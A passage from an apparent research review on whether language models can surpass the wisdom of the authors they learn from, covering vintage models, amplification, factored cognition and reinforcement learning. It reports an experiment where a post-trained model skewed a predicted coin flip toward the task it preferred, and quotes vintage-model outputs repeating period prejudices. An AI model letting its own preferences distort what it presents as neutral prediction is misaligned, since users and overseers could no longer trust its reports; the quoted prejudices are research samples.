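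No corpus labels its authors by wisdom the way chess records label players by rating. Literary prizes, citations and votes on forum posts come closest, but they partly measure popularity, so a model asked for a higher score might become more agreeable instead of wiser. Chess ratings also rise for different reasons at different levels. A model could plausibly extrapolate a trend toward fewer blunders, but strong players also have ideas that weaker players lack. If wisdom is similar, a model could extrapolate to an author who was never hasty or vain, but would have more trouble with one who understood something new.

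### Truthful personas

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model might learn without labels which authors are reliable, from the way they write. Encyclopedias and scientific journals are usually accurate on many subjects and share a style, while sources of misinformation have other features in common. A model can improve its predictions by grouping the accurate sources into a single truthful persona. It can then apply this persona to subjects on which it has seen little reliable writing.

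Two of their findings support this. They could predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be truthful before it began writing, which suggests that it was already imitating a particular kind of author. And when they fine-tuned a model on true answers about some topics, it became more truthful about unrelated ones. They also trained small models on arithmetic written by simulated authors, some of whom misunderstood the symbols. The models generalized truthfulness to new cases only when an author who was right about one symbol also tended to be right about others.

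A persona like this could help with the earlier example of ten disputed questions, where being right on one had no connection with being right on another. Suppose instead that a small group of careful authors are each right 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. About 11 percent of them would get all ten questions right, but a model that recognized their style and gave their most common answer to each question would very probably get all ten right.

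Such a model would be more reliable than nearly all of its authors, but it would keep any mistake that most careful authors share. Its reliability would also depend on the link between style and accuracy, which may be weak for wisdom. Wise people often admit uncertainty and consider other points of view, but so do people who have merely learned that this sounds wise. If fine-tuning on examples of good advice strengthens whatever the examples have in common, it may strengthen the measured tone more than the judgment.

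### What changes after post-training

After post-training, an assistant no longer faithfully predicts internet text, so the fusion objection applies to it less directly. Developers can train it to answer a request for a fusion plant blueprint by saying that nobody has built a working plant and then applying what physicists do know. It doesn't have to produce the text most likely to follow the request on a web page.

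The older behavior can return when the prompt doesn't look like a conversation. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual markers of a user and an assistant. The model produced technical data like that in a programmer's notebook file, apparently because the request could have been a line in one. So a developer who wants an assistant's best judgment about an idealized reflector should probably ask for it in a conversation rather than give the model a document the reflector supposedly wrote.

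Post-training can also affect a model's predictions of text other than the Assistant's replies. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant calculating the odds of a dice roll, and tails meant writing a script for poisoning a city's water. They cut the user's message off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across many versions of the experiment, it favored the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances.

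That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to predict what people would conclude. If an assistant's preferences can influence its prediction of a coin flip, they can also influence its prediction of a moral verdict. Post-training removes the mathematical reason to expect the model to write only what humans would have written, and also the reason to expect a simulated reflector to reach the reflector's conclusions rather than the Assistant's.

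It is uncertain how far the Assistant can differ from the characters in its corpus. The persona selection model implies that post-training can most easily give it traits that some character already has. Marks and colleagues expect difficulty with traits rare in both people and fiction, such as comfort with having no lasting memory or with being turned off. They recommend writing stories about AI characters with these traits and adding the stories to the training data. In support, they cite an experiment in which Tice and colleagues added descriptions of good AI behavior to the corpus and got a better-behaved assistant.

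This method is less promising for wisdom. A writer who is afraid of death can describe a character who isn't, but to show a character making wiser decisions than she could make herself, she would have to come up with those decisions. Calling the character a superintelligence doesn't help, just as calling a character a grandmaster doesn't enable a novelist to write down the moves. Marks and colleagues point out that if a character in a story says water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the error or may not know any better. An Assistant with a very wise persona can likewise fail because the underlying model can't portray that much wisdom.

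A novelist can create a character cleverer than herself by spending a week on a reply that the character gives at once. The character then seems quicker than any real person. The corpus contains many such characters, but a model that has to produce the reply immediately doesn't have that extra time to work on it.

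## Do models trained only on old text get past the views of their time?

Nobody today can check whether a simulated author is wiser than everyone alive. It is easier to check whether one is wiser than everyone in 1913, because people now know some things that authors then did not. Researchers can do this with a vintage model, which is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen year. Vintage models work on the same principle as the hypothetical model that predicted Brahe's journal, but they exist, and researchers can ask them about morality as well as planets.

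Researchers have to train these models from scratch. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that telling a modern model to answer as if it had an earlier cutoff doesn't reliably keep later information from affecting its answers, especially when that information is only causally related to the question. For example, a modern model asked to answer as if it were 1913 might never mention the First World War but still give a bleaker forecast for peace than the evidence available then would support.

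### A model from 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one of the largest vintage models. They trained talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" of the same design on web text, using the same amount of computing power.

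One test of talkie's expectations about the future measured how improbable the wording of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events, taken from a *New York Times* feature, was under the model. Descriptions of events after 1930 were more improbable, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, after which the improbability leveled off. This is roughly the pattern to expect from a model with no knowledge of later events. It reveals little about whether talkie could have foreseen any of them, because the vocabulary of a sentence about a satellite or a television network is part of what makes it improbable.

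A programming test comes closer to measuring ability, since nobody who wrote before 1931 had seen a modern programming language. Levine and colleagues showed vintage models a few short Python programs and asked them to write new ones. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places forward in the alphabet, and talkie had to write the decoding function. It did so correctly by copying the code and changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions.

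All the correct programs were one line long or small changes to the examples. Levine and colleagues also counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked, so lucky edits may explain some of the successes. The vintage models did far worse than models trained on the web, though they improved slowly as they got larger. People in 1930 already knew how to undo a cipher, so even the best of these programs applies an old idea in an unfamiliar notation.

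On standard tests, talkie also does worse than its modern twin. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 cuts its disadvantage in general knowledge by about half. Bad transcription probably accounts for some of the rest. Old books and newspapers exist only on paper, and the software that reads scanned pages makes many mistakes, such as turning "emerald green" in *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* into "e^merald ^reen". In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such text learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Newer AI transcription makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts, which would ruin the experiment.

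Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger model, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. They don't seem to have released it. In September, Yakura and colleagues still described the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest models of its kind.

### Later facts in old models

A vintage model's correct answer is impressive only if the answer wasn't in its training data, and keeping later text out is hard. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed some of his New Deal laws. It can also give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can come from misdated documents, or from introductions and footnotes that later editors added to old books.

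Luo, Shinnick and colleagues measured these leaks in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). They trained a model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They then asked several vintage models about 1,744 historical events and had a modern model grade the answers. The conversational version of talkie met a lenient standard for about 53 percent of the events before its cutoff and 0.9 percent of those after it (about nine events). The version of TypewriterLM with the least later knowledge still met that standard for about 0.3 percent of the events after 1913.

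One of TypewriterLM's leaks was the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced it to a library catalog that dates a journal by the year it began, which let volumes from decades later pass their filter. They warn that the model may also have absorbed social values from after 1913, which are harder to detect than facts. If TypewriterLM condemned racial segregation, it might have reached that view by reasoning from older principles or learned it from a misdated journal.

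Post-training can also bring in modern attitudes. Levine and colleagues began with questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. To make talkie better at following instructions, they then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its replies, and finally trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. The judge's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. An earlier version of talkie came out of this process writing listicles. If a modern judge can teach a model from 1930 a modern style, it might also teach it some modern opinions.

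Luo and colleagues took more care over this. They limited each training reply to words from a particular passage written before 1913, plus common function words such as "the". Modern models still helped select the replies and wrote some of the questions. The stricter method didn't make TypewriterLM more capable than talkie, which is larger and learned from far more text.

Neither model is very capable. On a common-sense test in which the model chooses the best continuation of a passage, talkie scored 50 percent and TypewriterLM 36 percent, while guessing would score 25. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with about an eighth of talkie's parameters, scored 49. The low scores are partly due to the test's modern English, since TypewriterLM did better when the researchers rewrote the passages in an older style. Still, a model at this level doesn't match the thinkers of its time, and the same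 weaknesses could explain a failure to surpass them.

### Physics after 1900

Scientific discovery offers a clearer test than moral opinion, because later evidence showed which ideas were right. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The programmer Michael Hla tried something similar with GPT-1900, a 3.29-billion-parameter model trained on 22 billion tokens of text written before 1900.

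Hla gave GPT-1900 experimental results that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, and the model had to work out why that physics failed. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal only if its frequency is high enough, no matter how bright the light is. Another was the spectrum of light from hot objects. Physicists eventually explained both by supposing that light carries energy in fixed amounts, an idea that led to quantum theory.

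Hla's model was first trained to predict old text. Its model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, lists three later stages: further training on physics texts, fine-tuning on physics examples, and reinforcement learning that rewarded reasoning about the contradictions. The resulting model scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and the card lists a later version that did better. The card doesn't explain how answers are scored. According to the card, Hla chose the version of the model from the point in training when its score on this evaluation peaked, so the score is probably somewhat higher than it would be on new problems.

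The score therefore can't show how much the base model could have discovered. Someone who knew how physics had turned out picked the experiments that mattered, whereas physicists in 1900 had to find them among many puzzles that led nowhere. The rewards may also have pointed the model toward the right answers. Luo and colleagues add that modern language models wrote the replies in GPT-1900's instruction tuning, and these could have contained traces of later physics. General relativity would be even harder to reach this way. The main observation that contradicted older theories of gravity was a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, and Einstein reached his theory mostly by thinking about acceleration and free fall.

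*Nothing from Something* (2026) tests a much simpler discovery in a more controlled setting. Researchers trained models with GPT-2's design on arithmetic without zero, then gave them problems that require zero. Even this was difficult for the models, though they did better if they had first learned ordinary language, perhaps because language has many ways to talk about nothing. The result counts against a strict ceiling on ability, but it also shows how much help a small model needs to find a concept missing from its data.

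### Moral verdicts from the past

On moral questions, a base model trained on old text mostly does what the loss formula predicts. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes small models trained on Polish text from before 1918. When the researchers gave them the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", both models continued it like a newspaper column of the time. The smaller one produced the stock figure of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a demographic study with made-up figures. It put 700,000 foreign Jews in a province where, three lines away, it put only 82,000 Jews. A neutral opening about news from Warsaw led to a birth notice.

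The prompt in that experiment named the topic, and a faithful predictor should answer such a prompt with whatever the period's newspapers printed. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the models would have written if the prompt had implied a wiser author. But it is a concrete case of the ceiling on output, because the models reproduced the era's errors along with its style.

Yakura and colleagues tested talkie's moral judgments more systematically. They turned 12 questions from old opinion surveys into unfinished sentences on subjects such as contraception, the death penalty, abortion and paid work for married women. To find the model's usual position, they had it complete each sentence 25 times with a one-word verdict followed by a short reason. In its answers, spanking a misbehaving child was justifiable because it prevents worse behavior, and marriage between people of different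 races was "unsuccessful" because racial differences disturb the harmony of a marriage.

GPT-5.5, given the same sentences, took the opposite side on 10 of the 12. The researchers chose contested questions, so that proportion doesn't apply to moral questions in general. They also compared talkie's verdicts on eight subjects with the oldest available Gallup polls, and the verdicts matched the polls on five. The polls began only in 1935 and some were much later, so the three disagreements could mean that talkie misrepresents its period or that public opinion had changed by then.

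The procedure left no room for reflection, since talkie gave its verdict before its reason. Yakura and colleagues found that 121 participants who talked to the model became less inclined to think that people were more moral a century ago. Some noticed that the model endorsed equality in general but not for particular groups, and challenged it on the inconsistency. An idealized reflector from 1930 would have had to resolve this same conflict. The study didn't measure whether the model changed its mind.

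Nobody appears to have published the most direct test of the ceiling argument, which would be to have a vintage model reflect at length on slavery, women's suffrage or the treatment of animals, and measure whether its judgments moved toward those of later generations. The model talkie would be unsuitable for testing slavery or suffrage. By 1930 the United States and Britain had long since abolished slavery, and women could vote in both countries, so talkie could have learned the later views from its corpus. A test on suffrage needs a model with an earlier cutoff, such as TypewriterLM, and a test on slavery needs a cutoff earlier still, for which there is less text.

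### Forecasting moral change

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to predict changes in values directly. They worried that AI systems trained on today's preferences would entrench today's moral mistakes, and proposed that the systems learn how human values have changed instead. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from the thirteenth century to the twenty-first, made two models for each century, and used thousands of questions to measure each model's values on 19 dimensions.

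In one challenge, an AI system receives preferences from one century after another and has to end up close to the values of later centuries. The simplest method trains the system on each century's preferences as they arrive. An "extrapolative" method also trains it on a forecast that continues the trend. For instance, if support for a practice fell from 60 to 50 percent over one century, a straight-line forecast for the next century would be 40 percent.

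Extrapolation had mixed results. With one common method of training on preferences, the best extrapolative system scored 29.5, compared with 23.3 for the best system that only followed along. With another common method, following along scored slightly higher, 31.7 to 31.3. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive.

Qiu and colleagues also didn't train their century models only on old text. They started with Meta's Llama 3, which had been trained on the modern web, and trained it further on old text, so even the thirteenth-century model had already learned how later history turned out. They acknowledge that the models reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent. At best, the experiment tested whether a forecast could approach the values of other models, whose connection to medieval people was fairly loose.

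Opinion polls provide a firmer but much shorter record. The General Social Survey has recorded Americans' views on subjects such as same-sex relationships, marijuana and abortion since 1972. In a test on past surveys, language models forecast changes in these attitudes 2.2 times better than standard statistical trend lines. However, the models had probably been trained on text about many of those changes, so some of their accuracy may have come from memorization.

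The 2024 survey allowed a fairer test, because its results came after GPT-4o's training. GPT-4o forecast that attitudes would keep becoming more liberal, but they had become less so. The reversal occurred across demographic groups and was strongest among Republicans and young adults. GPT-4o had apparently learned the long trend in its corpus but not when a trend provokes a backlash.

GPT-4o's failure to forecast the reversal was a failure of practical wisdom, but not necessarily a moral one. A correct forecast would have reflected a better understanding of American politics, but it would not by itself have shown that the new attitudes were wiser than the old ones.

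### What a test of moral reflection would need

A vintage model could favor a later moral view without going beyond the writers it was trained on, by imitating the many dissenters in old text. Crooked Timber's *Anti-presentism = anti-wokeism ?* (2023) argues that there was no time in modern history when slavery was generally accepted, and that the slaveholders who signed the Declaration of Independence are condemned by their own words. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer. By 1913, women were voting in New Zealand, Australia, Finland and Norway.

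Picking out the right minority would still be valuable. In the earlier inheritance dispute, one judge in twenty gave the wisest verdict, and a model had no way to tell which one. Testing a vintage model could show whether asking for a wiser author makes it more likely to side with the dissenters whom later generations agreed with. If it does, that would be evidence against a ceiling at the level of ordinary authors, but it wouldn't test whether there is a ceiling at the level of the wisest author.

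The experiment would also need questions on which reformers turned out to be wrong. In 1907 Indiana passed a law for the compulsory sterilization of people officials considered unfit to have children, and many educated people then thought such laws were progressive. Suppose a 1913 model supports women's suffrage in 50 percent of its ordinary answers and compulsory sterilization in 40 percent. If asking it to reflect at length raised these figures to 80 and 70 percent, the model would have learned to sound like a reformer. If support for suffrage rose while support for sterilization fell, it would be much more plausible that reflection had improved its judgment.

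Questions about things that didn't yet exist might test the ceiling more directly, since there would be no dissenters to imitate. An experimenter could describe organ transplants in terms that a reader in 1913 would understand, and ask whether a surgeon may take a dead man's kidney to save a stranger without permission from the dead man's family. The model would have to apply older ideas about property, burial and rescue to a new case, much as talkie applied an old idea about ciphers to Python. People have since debated the question for decades, but they still don't all agree, and countries have different rules.

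Asking a model to reflect for longer may not help if it reflects the way the people who wrote its training text did. White abolitionists in America appealed to the Golden Rule and to the equality of all people before God. Defenders of slavery accepted such principles in the abstract but disputed how they applied, so the appeals settled little. A model that faithfully continued a slaveholder's essay for another fifty pages might just produce a longer defense of slavery.

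The surviving record also leaves out many people who could have corrected the views of their time. Yakura and colleagues note that it favors literate people with connections to institutions, and TypewriterLM's corpus comes almost entirely from Harvard's library collections. Enslaved people knew a great deal about slavery that was seldom published. The introduction to *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, also cautions that a model of a period's texts may not be a model of the minds behind them. Some authors must have had misgivings they never dared to write down, and a model trained on their books would have little chance of learning about them.

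Even a perfect experiment would compare the model with what people later believed, which may differ from what they would have endorsed after careful thought, since wars, new technology, migration and fashion also change opinions. *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) leaves open whether societies improve morally over time, even in the attitudes they express, and outlines a way to test this. Schwitzgebel sees some reason to think they do, since many cultures once celebrated wars of conquest that most people now condemn. But people today make that judgment by today's standards, and if nearly everyone now shares a moral error, a vintage model that avoided it would score lower.

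## Can longer reasoning carry a model beyond the people it imitates?

An idealized reflector is supposed to have a very long time to think, and developers can cheaply give a language model a lot of time by letting it write many pages of reasoning before it answers. Each step might be no better than one an ordinary person could take, yet enough of them might lead to a judgment that no person has reached. Nobody has yet tried this by having a vintage model reflect on women's suffrage for the equivalent of a century.

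### What writing out the steps adds

A model computes each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence before it produces the token. If it writes down an intermediate result, later passes can start from that result. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can in principle carry out up to 100,000 layers of computation in sequence. But the output of the last layers reaches the first layers of the next pass only as a written token, which loses much of the detail.

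Written steps can also connect facts that never appear together in the corpus, such as who Mira's teacher was and where he was born. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) studies when such steps help.

If A affects C only through B, the calculation is

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) P(B | A)

Suppose transport studies show that closing a bus line gives each elderly passenger a 60 percent chance of missing a clinic appointment. Suppose medical studies show that 20 percent of patients who miss an appointment end up in hospital, compared with 5 percent of those who don't. A passenger's chance of ending up in hospital is then 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 14 percent. A model could work this out even if no author had connected bus lines with hospital admissions.

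Prystawski and colleagues tested the idea by training small models on artificial data about 100 variables that influenced one another. Each training example showed only a cluster of closely related variables, and some pairs never appeared together. The models estimated the relationships between those pairs more accurately when they filled in other variables first. This didn't help when the examples showed nearly all the variables. When the clusters contained largely unrelated variables, the models had no reliable steps to chain together, and their answers stayed close to the overall frequency of each outcome. If a model lacked well-supported steps on a moral question, the equivalent would be to give the conventional verdict.

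Longer chains weren't noticeably more accurate than shorter ones in that experiment. Modern reasoning models, which write out hypotheses, calculations and checks before answering, also produce some steps they don't need. *Think Less, Locally* (2026) describes a method that finds points where a model's reasoning already supports its answer, and trains the model to finish more briefly from there. The method depends on knowing which answers are correct, so researchers can't use it to find the point at which a model has thought enough about a family quarrel.

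### A person who can consult copies of himself

Paul Christiano proposed a way to define an enormous amount of thinking using only steps that a person could carry out. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a man called Hugh has a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", and said it was the best way he knew to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though it had plenty of problems.

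In an example from *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), Hugh has to choose between two designs for a city's public transit. Suppose he has fifteen minutes. He asks one copy of himself which design would be more useful, another which would cost less, and a third what could go wrong with each. The first copy also has fifteen minutes, and asks further copies which groups each design would serve badly, how many people would ride and how often the trains would be late. Each copy combines the answers he receives and reports back to whoever asked him.

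Each copy does at most fifteen minutes of ordinary thinking. But if each consults three others, down to ten levels below Hugh, the whole process involves 88,573 people and about 22,000 hours of thinking, or eleven years of full-time work.

Some of the questions are moral, such as how much a saving today is worth compared with a cost in thirty years, and whose inconvenience matters most. Consulting 88,573 copies of Hugh doesn't pool different points of view on these questions. If he assumes without noticing that only commuters' time counts, so do all his copies, and perhaps none of them asks about elderly people traveling to a clinic.

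HCH could still expose inconsistencies. One copy might say that everyone's time counts equally, while another says that a line used mostly by pensioners isn't worth keeping. When Hugh sees both answers, he may notice the conflict, as some people noticed a similar one in talkie's answers. He then has to give up one of the two views, and can use only his present judgment to choose which.

A commenter objected that the definition may have many solutions, some of them weird. For instance, a message might be so persuasive that Hugh would repeat it whenever the machine gave it to him. A machine that answered every question with that message would then answer exactly as Hugh would. Limiting the number of levels removes this ambiguity, because the copies at the bottom have no machine and must answer on their own.

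A related proposal from the discussion of Trott's plan gives the copies much more time. A computer would simulate a thousand copies of Christiano living together comfortably forever, and an AI would carry out a plan once a large majority agreed on it. These copies could spend decades learning a subject, while Hugh's copies have only fifteen minutes.

### Training a model to imitate the whole process

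Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei's paper describes a training method, iterated amplification, that approximates a process like HCH without needing thousands of people. For the transit decision, it would work like this:

1. The model starts by answering at random, so Hugh ignores it and answers some easy questions himself, such as how long people wait for a night bus.
2. The model learns to imitate those answers.
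3. Hugh takes a slightly harder question, such as which groups a design would serve badly. He breaks it into easy questions, puts them to the model and combines its answers.
4. The model learns to give the combined answer directly.
5. Hugh uses the improved model to help him with harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

If all goes well, the model ends up approximating a very large team of copies of Hugh. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this version imitative amplification, because the model learns only by imitation. The model learns from Hugh working with its own previous version, a combination that can improve every round, whereas the ceiling argument assumes that a model learns from a fixed corpus by human authors.

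Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network, using a hand-written program in place of Hugh. The model learned nearly as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break up a question, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. The researchers point out that they did not test whether people can break up interesting real problems.

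The model was also always a little less accurate than the combination it imitated. At the next level of difficulty, the combination needed several of the model's answers to be right at once, so the model's mistakes affected later rounds.

Christiano thought that if HCH used an existing predictor to simulate a person who consults the same predictor, the result couldn't be more capable than the predictor itself, and he suspected it would be less capable. It might still produce better output than the predictor does when imitating an author working alone, because the simulated person would have a great deal of help.

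### People solving problems in pieces

The research nonprofit Ought tested whether people could solve hard problems by dividing them into small pieces, an approach it called factored cognition. Ought (2018) had groups answer reading questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test, with most participants working for 90 seconds at a time. One person can answer such a question in five to ten minutes, but the groups needed at least one to two hours. Sessions lasted an hour, so the groups finished only a few questions.

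Ought also ran relays in which each participant worked on a mathematical programming puzzle for ten minutes and left notes for the next. In 281 attempts at 40 puzzles, the participants solved four. One participant recalled opening ten-page documents that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole ten minutes reading. These results are weak evidence against factored cognition, because some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either. An organizer wrote in the discussion of *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that there wasn't much to conclude about the larger scientific question.

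In 2019 Ought switched to having people judge finished answers piece by piece, since checking answers is often easier than finding them. The number of pieces still grew very quickly. According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), 22 people worked on one question for more than two months, in 195 assignments, without reaching an answer.

The clearest results came from arguments about Roger Ebert's film reviews. Ought (2020) tested whether judges could tell true claims about a review from false ones when each judge saw only one step of the argument and never the whole review. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the method classified 69 percent of the 49 claims correctly. It accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose the settings for combining the judgments after seeing the results, and other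 reasonable settings gave accuracy as low as 55 percent.

Some true claims failed because the evidence was spread through the text. In one film review, no single sentence revealed much about the film's quality, but the whole paragraph was clearly favorable. Willa's knowledge of her children may be similar. It comes from years of living with them and may not divide into facts that separate people could assess.

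A language model can read an entire review at once and doesn't get tired, so some of these difficulties matter less for models than they did for Ought's volunteers. They come back when a problem is too large for one model to consider as a whole.

### Small errors in long chains

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that long outputs fail because errors accumulate. Today's language models are mostly autoregressive, which means that they write each token on the basis of the ones before it. If each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, and the model can never get back, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

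(1 − e)ⁿ

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) traces the best-known version of the argument to a 2022 paper by LeCun. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he was still telling audiences in September 2025 that autoregressive models "are doomed".

The formula also applies to whole steps of reasoning. If each step has a 1 percent chance of error, a chain of 100 steps has about a 37 percent chance of being sound. If the model immediately catches nine in ten of its errors, the error rate falls to 0.1 percent and the chain's chance of being sound rises to about 90 percent. But this only lets the model reason for ten times as many steps at the same reliability, and a thousand years of reflection would take far more than a thousand steps.

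The result is very different if a model can recover from an error. Suppose a model that is on track still has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each step, but one that has gone wrong has a 10 percent chance of getting back on track. As the chain grows, the chance that the model is on track levels off at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91 percent.

| Number of steps | No errors caught | Nine in ten caught at once | 10% chance of recovery at each step |
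|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 91% |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 0.005% | 91% |

*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that LeCun called the independence of errors a strong assumption. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* thought LeCun's argument was already refuted, because models do better when they reason in writing before they answer. AI systems have since proved theorems, which makes it very hard to believe that long reasoning must fail.

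Researchers can also make it easier for a model to correct its reasoning. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), a model writes one step per paragraph, outputs the number of the step with the likely error, and tries again from there.

A base model may have more trouble recovering from a mistake, because the mistake is also evidence about the author. Karvonen's chess model played badly after a random opening because it inferred that the players were weak. Similarly, a base model that has just written a careless argument should predict another from the same author. Training that rewards correct answers can teach a model to go back and fix the mistake instead.

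But the model can recover only from errors it recognizes. Suppose one error in ten rests on an assumption that nearly every author in the corpus shares, so the model never sees anything wrong with it. Then each step has a 0.1 percent chance of adding an error that rereading will not remove, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps without one is again about 37 percent. A proof checker can find a mistake that every mathematician has missed, but Hugh has no similar way to find out that he undervalued pensioners' time.

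### The order of the arguments

Even if every step is reasonable, a person's final views may depend on which arguments came first. An early critic of Yudkowsky's idea of extrapolation pointed out that a person's mood on hearing an argument could influence whether they came to trust it, and each argument they trusted would then influence how they judged the next.

The mathematician George Pólya's model of drawing colored balls from an urn shows how far this can go. Suppose Hugh begins with one argument for cheaper fares and one for more frequent trains. The chance that the next argument he accepts is for cheaper fares equals the share of his accepted arguments that already favor them. After he has accepted a thousand arguments, one more hardly changes that share, but the share at which he settles is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. If an identical Hugh started again,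 he would become just as sure of himself but would probably settle at a different share.

A strong enough argument can overturn an opinion someone has held for years, and a valid proof is valid regardless of what a mathematician read first. But some arguments, including many moral ones, draw their force from other things a person already believes. Reaching a settled view through such arguments, even after long reflection, isn't good evidence that the view is right.

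With simulated people, unlike real ones, developers could run the same reflection a thousand times with the arguments in different orders and keep only the conclusions that nearly all the runs reached. This fits Yudkowsky's rule that the AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere. In the discussion of Trott's plan, one critic doubted that the runs would agree on anything substantial. The person who suggested the thousand Christianos accepted that small changes to the setup could lead to quite different futures, but thought it would be a pretty good outcome if the AI followed one of them at random.

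The commenter who suggested a more modest target, thinking ten times as long, compared reflection to searching a landscape for its lowest point. The landscape seems from a distance to have a single valley, but a closer look finds many separate hollows where the search could end. That is a reason to ask a model for ten years of reflection instead of a thousand. Ten years is also closer to what real authors have done.

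### Reflection that changes the person reflecting

A corpus contains many books that took twenty years to write, but it records very little of what their writers read, argued about and lived through in that time, or how it changed them. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that a model with fixed parameters can't reproduce this kind of change, even if it is trained on better records.

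Byrnes's main example is a program that teaches itself the video game Breakout, starting from random moves and adjusting its own parameters over a million rounds. Suppose a second network, of the kind used for language models, learns to predict the program's moves throughout this training, and developers then freeze the second network's parameters. To keep imitating the program as it learns, the frozen network would have to reproduce the effects of millions of adjustments without changing its own parameters. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out what that much learning produces is to run the learning process itself.

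Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. He thinks a language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying an introductory subject, but not Joe spending years building a field unlike anything in the corpus.

Byrnes uses another thought experiment to argue that keeping notes would not make up for a model's fixed parameters. Developers put several linear algebra textbooks into the prompt of a model that has never seen any linear algebra. A human student would spend months learning what a matrix is before trying to understand the ideas that depend on it. The model has to make sense of the books anew for every token it writes, using parameters that have learned nothing from them. Byrnes expects it to find its own notes as unintelligible as the textbooks.

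Other researchers in the discussion disagreed, and one argued that a model could learn to write explanations suited to its own early layers, which would let later passes grasp a new concept quickly. Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes wrote in March 2026. AI systems have since proved important theorems, which counts somewhat against his view, but a new theorem doesn't always require a new set of concepts.

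If Byrnes is right, this is a serious problem for a simulated council that has deliberated for a thousand years, since its moral ideas might be as far from ours as linear algebra is from counting. HCH has a similar problem, because no copy of Hugh can learn linear algebra in fifteen minutes. The objection applies less to iterated amplification, since training changes the model's parameters in every round.

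*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that methods that let models keep updating their parameters as they work may be closer than most people assume. Byrnes would count a system that did this successfully as a real learner instead of an imitator. Its developers would then need a way to tell whether it was changing for the better.

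## Has reinforcement learning taken models past the humans they learned from?

Breakout keeps score, so anyone could tell whether Byrnes's program was improving. Reinforcement learning makes the moves that led to high scores more likely, whether or not a person would have played them.

### A training target without an author

Suppose a model answers a question x with a text y, and a checker gives the answer a reward R(x, y). Training changes the model's parameters θ to increase the average reward

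J(θ) = E[R(x, y)], with y drawn from p_θ(y | x)

*Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual version of reinforcement learning for language models, in which the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. Cross-entropy loss measures how well a model predicts what an author wrote, whereas this reward depends only on the final answer, so a correct solution that nobody has written before gets the same reward as one from a textbook.

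In the goldfish example, a perfect imitator says "months" 30 percent of the time. If "months" gets a reward of 1 and "seconds" gets 0, the imitator's average reward is 0.3. Training on this reward pushes the model to say "months", the correct answer, more often than the writers did.

Many developers deliberately keep some of the writers' influence by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. If the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model p₀, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to

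p₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β)

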